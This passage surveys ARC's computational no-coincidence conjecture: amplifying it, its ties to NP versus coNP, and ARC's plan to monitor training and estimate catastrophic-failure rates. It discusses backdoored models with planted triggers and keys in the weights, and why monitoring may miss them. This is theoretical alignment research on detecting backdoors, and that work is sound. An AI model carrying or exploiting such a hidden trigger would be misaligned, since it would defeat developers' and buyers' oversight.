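*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) studies how far the 99% can be raised. Its method runs the checker on a circuit $C$ and then on a second circuit $f(C)$, which is avoiding exactly when the checker did not wrongly accept $C$. A fast program can compute $f(C)$ from $C$ because deciding whether the checker wrongly accepted $C$ is an NP question. Every avoiding $C$ passes both tests, but some wrongly accepted circuits may fail the second.

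The argument assumes that each round removes at least a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the remaining mistakes, so after $m$ rounds the error is at most $0.01\,(1-\delta)^m$. With $\delta=0.1$, it takes 88 rounds to bring the error down to one in a million. If each translation squares the size of the circuit, the exponent in the running time grows by a factor of $2^{88}$, which keeps the running time polynomial but makes it far too long to be practical.

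Hilton finds the amplified conjecture plausible but sees no reason why the assumption about $\delta$ should hold. An amplification that needed far fewer resources would be suspicious, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size. If reducing the error took few enough resources, the checker could become perfect, and NP would equal coNP. The post's author is inclined to think that the conjecture is false, but notes that a refutation would also prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP. A refutation should therefore be very hard to find. A proof may not exist, since ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of set theory.

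### Existence and search

Nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation by October 2026. ARC has said that a refutation might lead it to stop believing that neural networks are explainable and to change direction. But a refutation could rest on strange circuits that nobody would train. Neyman points out that it could also be non-constructive, showing that every checker fails on some circuit without identifying any such circuit. It would not show that a model with a deliberately planted backdoor lacks an explanation, because the person who planted the backdoor has one.

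In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. The second claim fails for planted structure, because drawing a key takes a fraction of a second but recovering it from the weights is infeasible. Christiano hopes that when gradient descent has found a behaviour, a similar search might also find its explanation.

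*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC wants to get the advice. Researchers would monitor training, detect structure as it enters the weights, and turn it into advice. An estimator would use this advice, rather than samples of the model's behaviour, to predict how often the model fails catastrophically, and developers would train the model to lower that estimate. One such algorithm already estimates the average output of random multilayer networks on Gaussian inputs more efficiently than sampling does.

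An estimator that treats $r$ as a random string estimates that a random input to the trigger program produces a 1 with probability $2^{-256}$. If the program has a trigger, the true probability is $2^{-128}$, and only an estimator that receives $s$ as advice can give it. Even this figure is misleading if the key-holder chooses the inputs, so the estimator also needs a realistic description of the inputs the model will receive.

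Monitoring could capture structure that training creates, and it is most promising for a developer who controls the whole process. It would miss a seed or a pancake key already in the starting weights, unless it also covered the sampling of those weights. A buyer who receives only the finished weights cannot monitor training and would have to rely on the provider for the advice.
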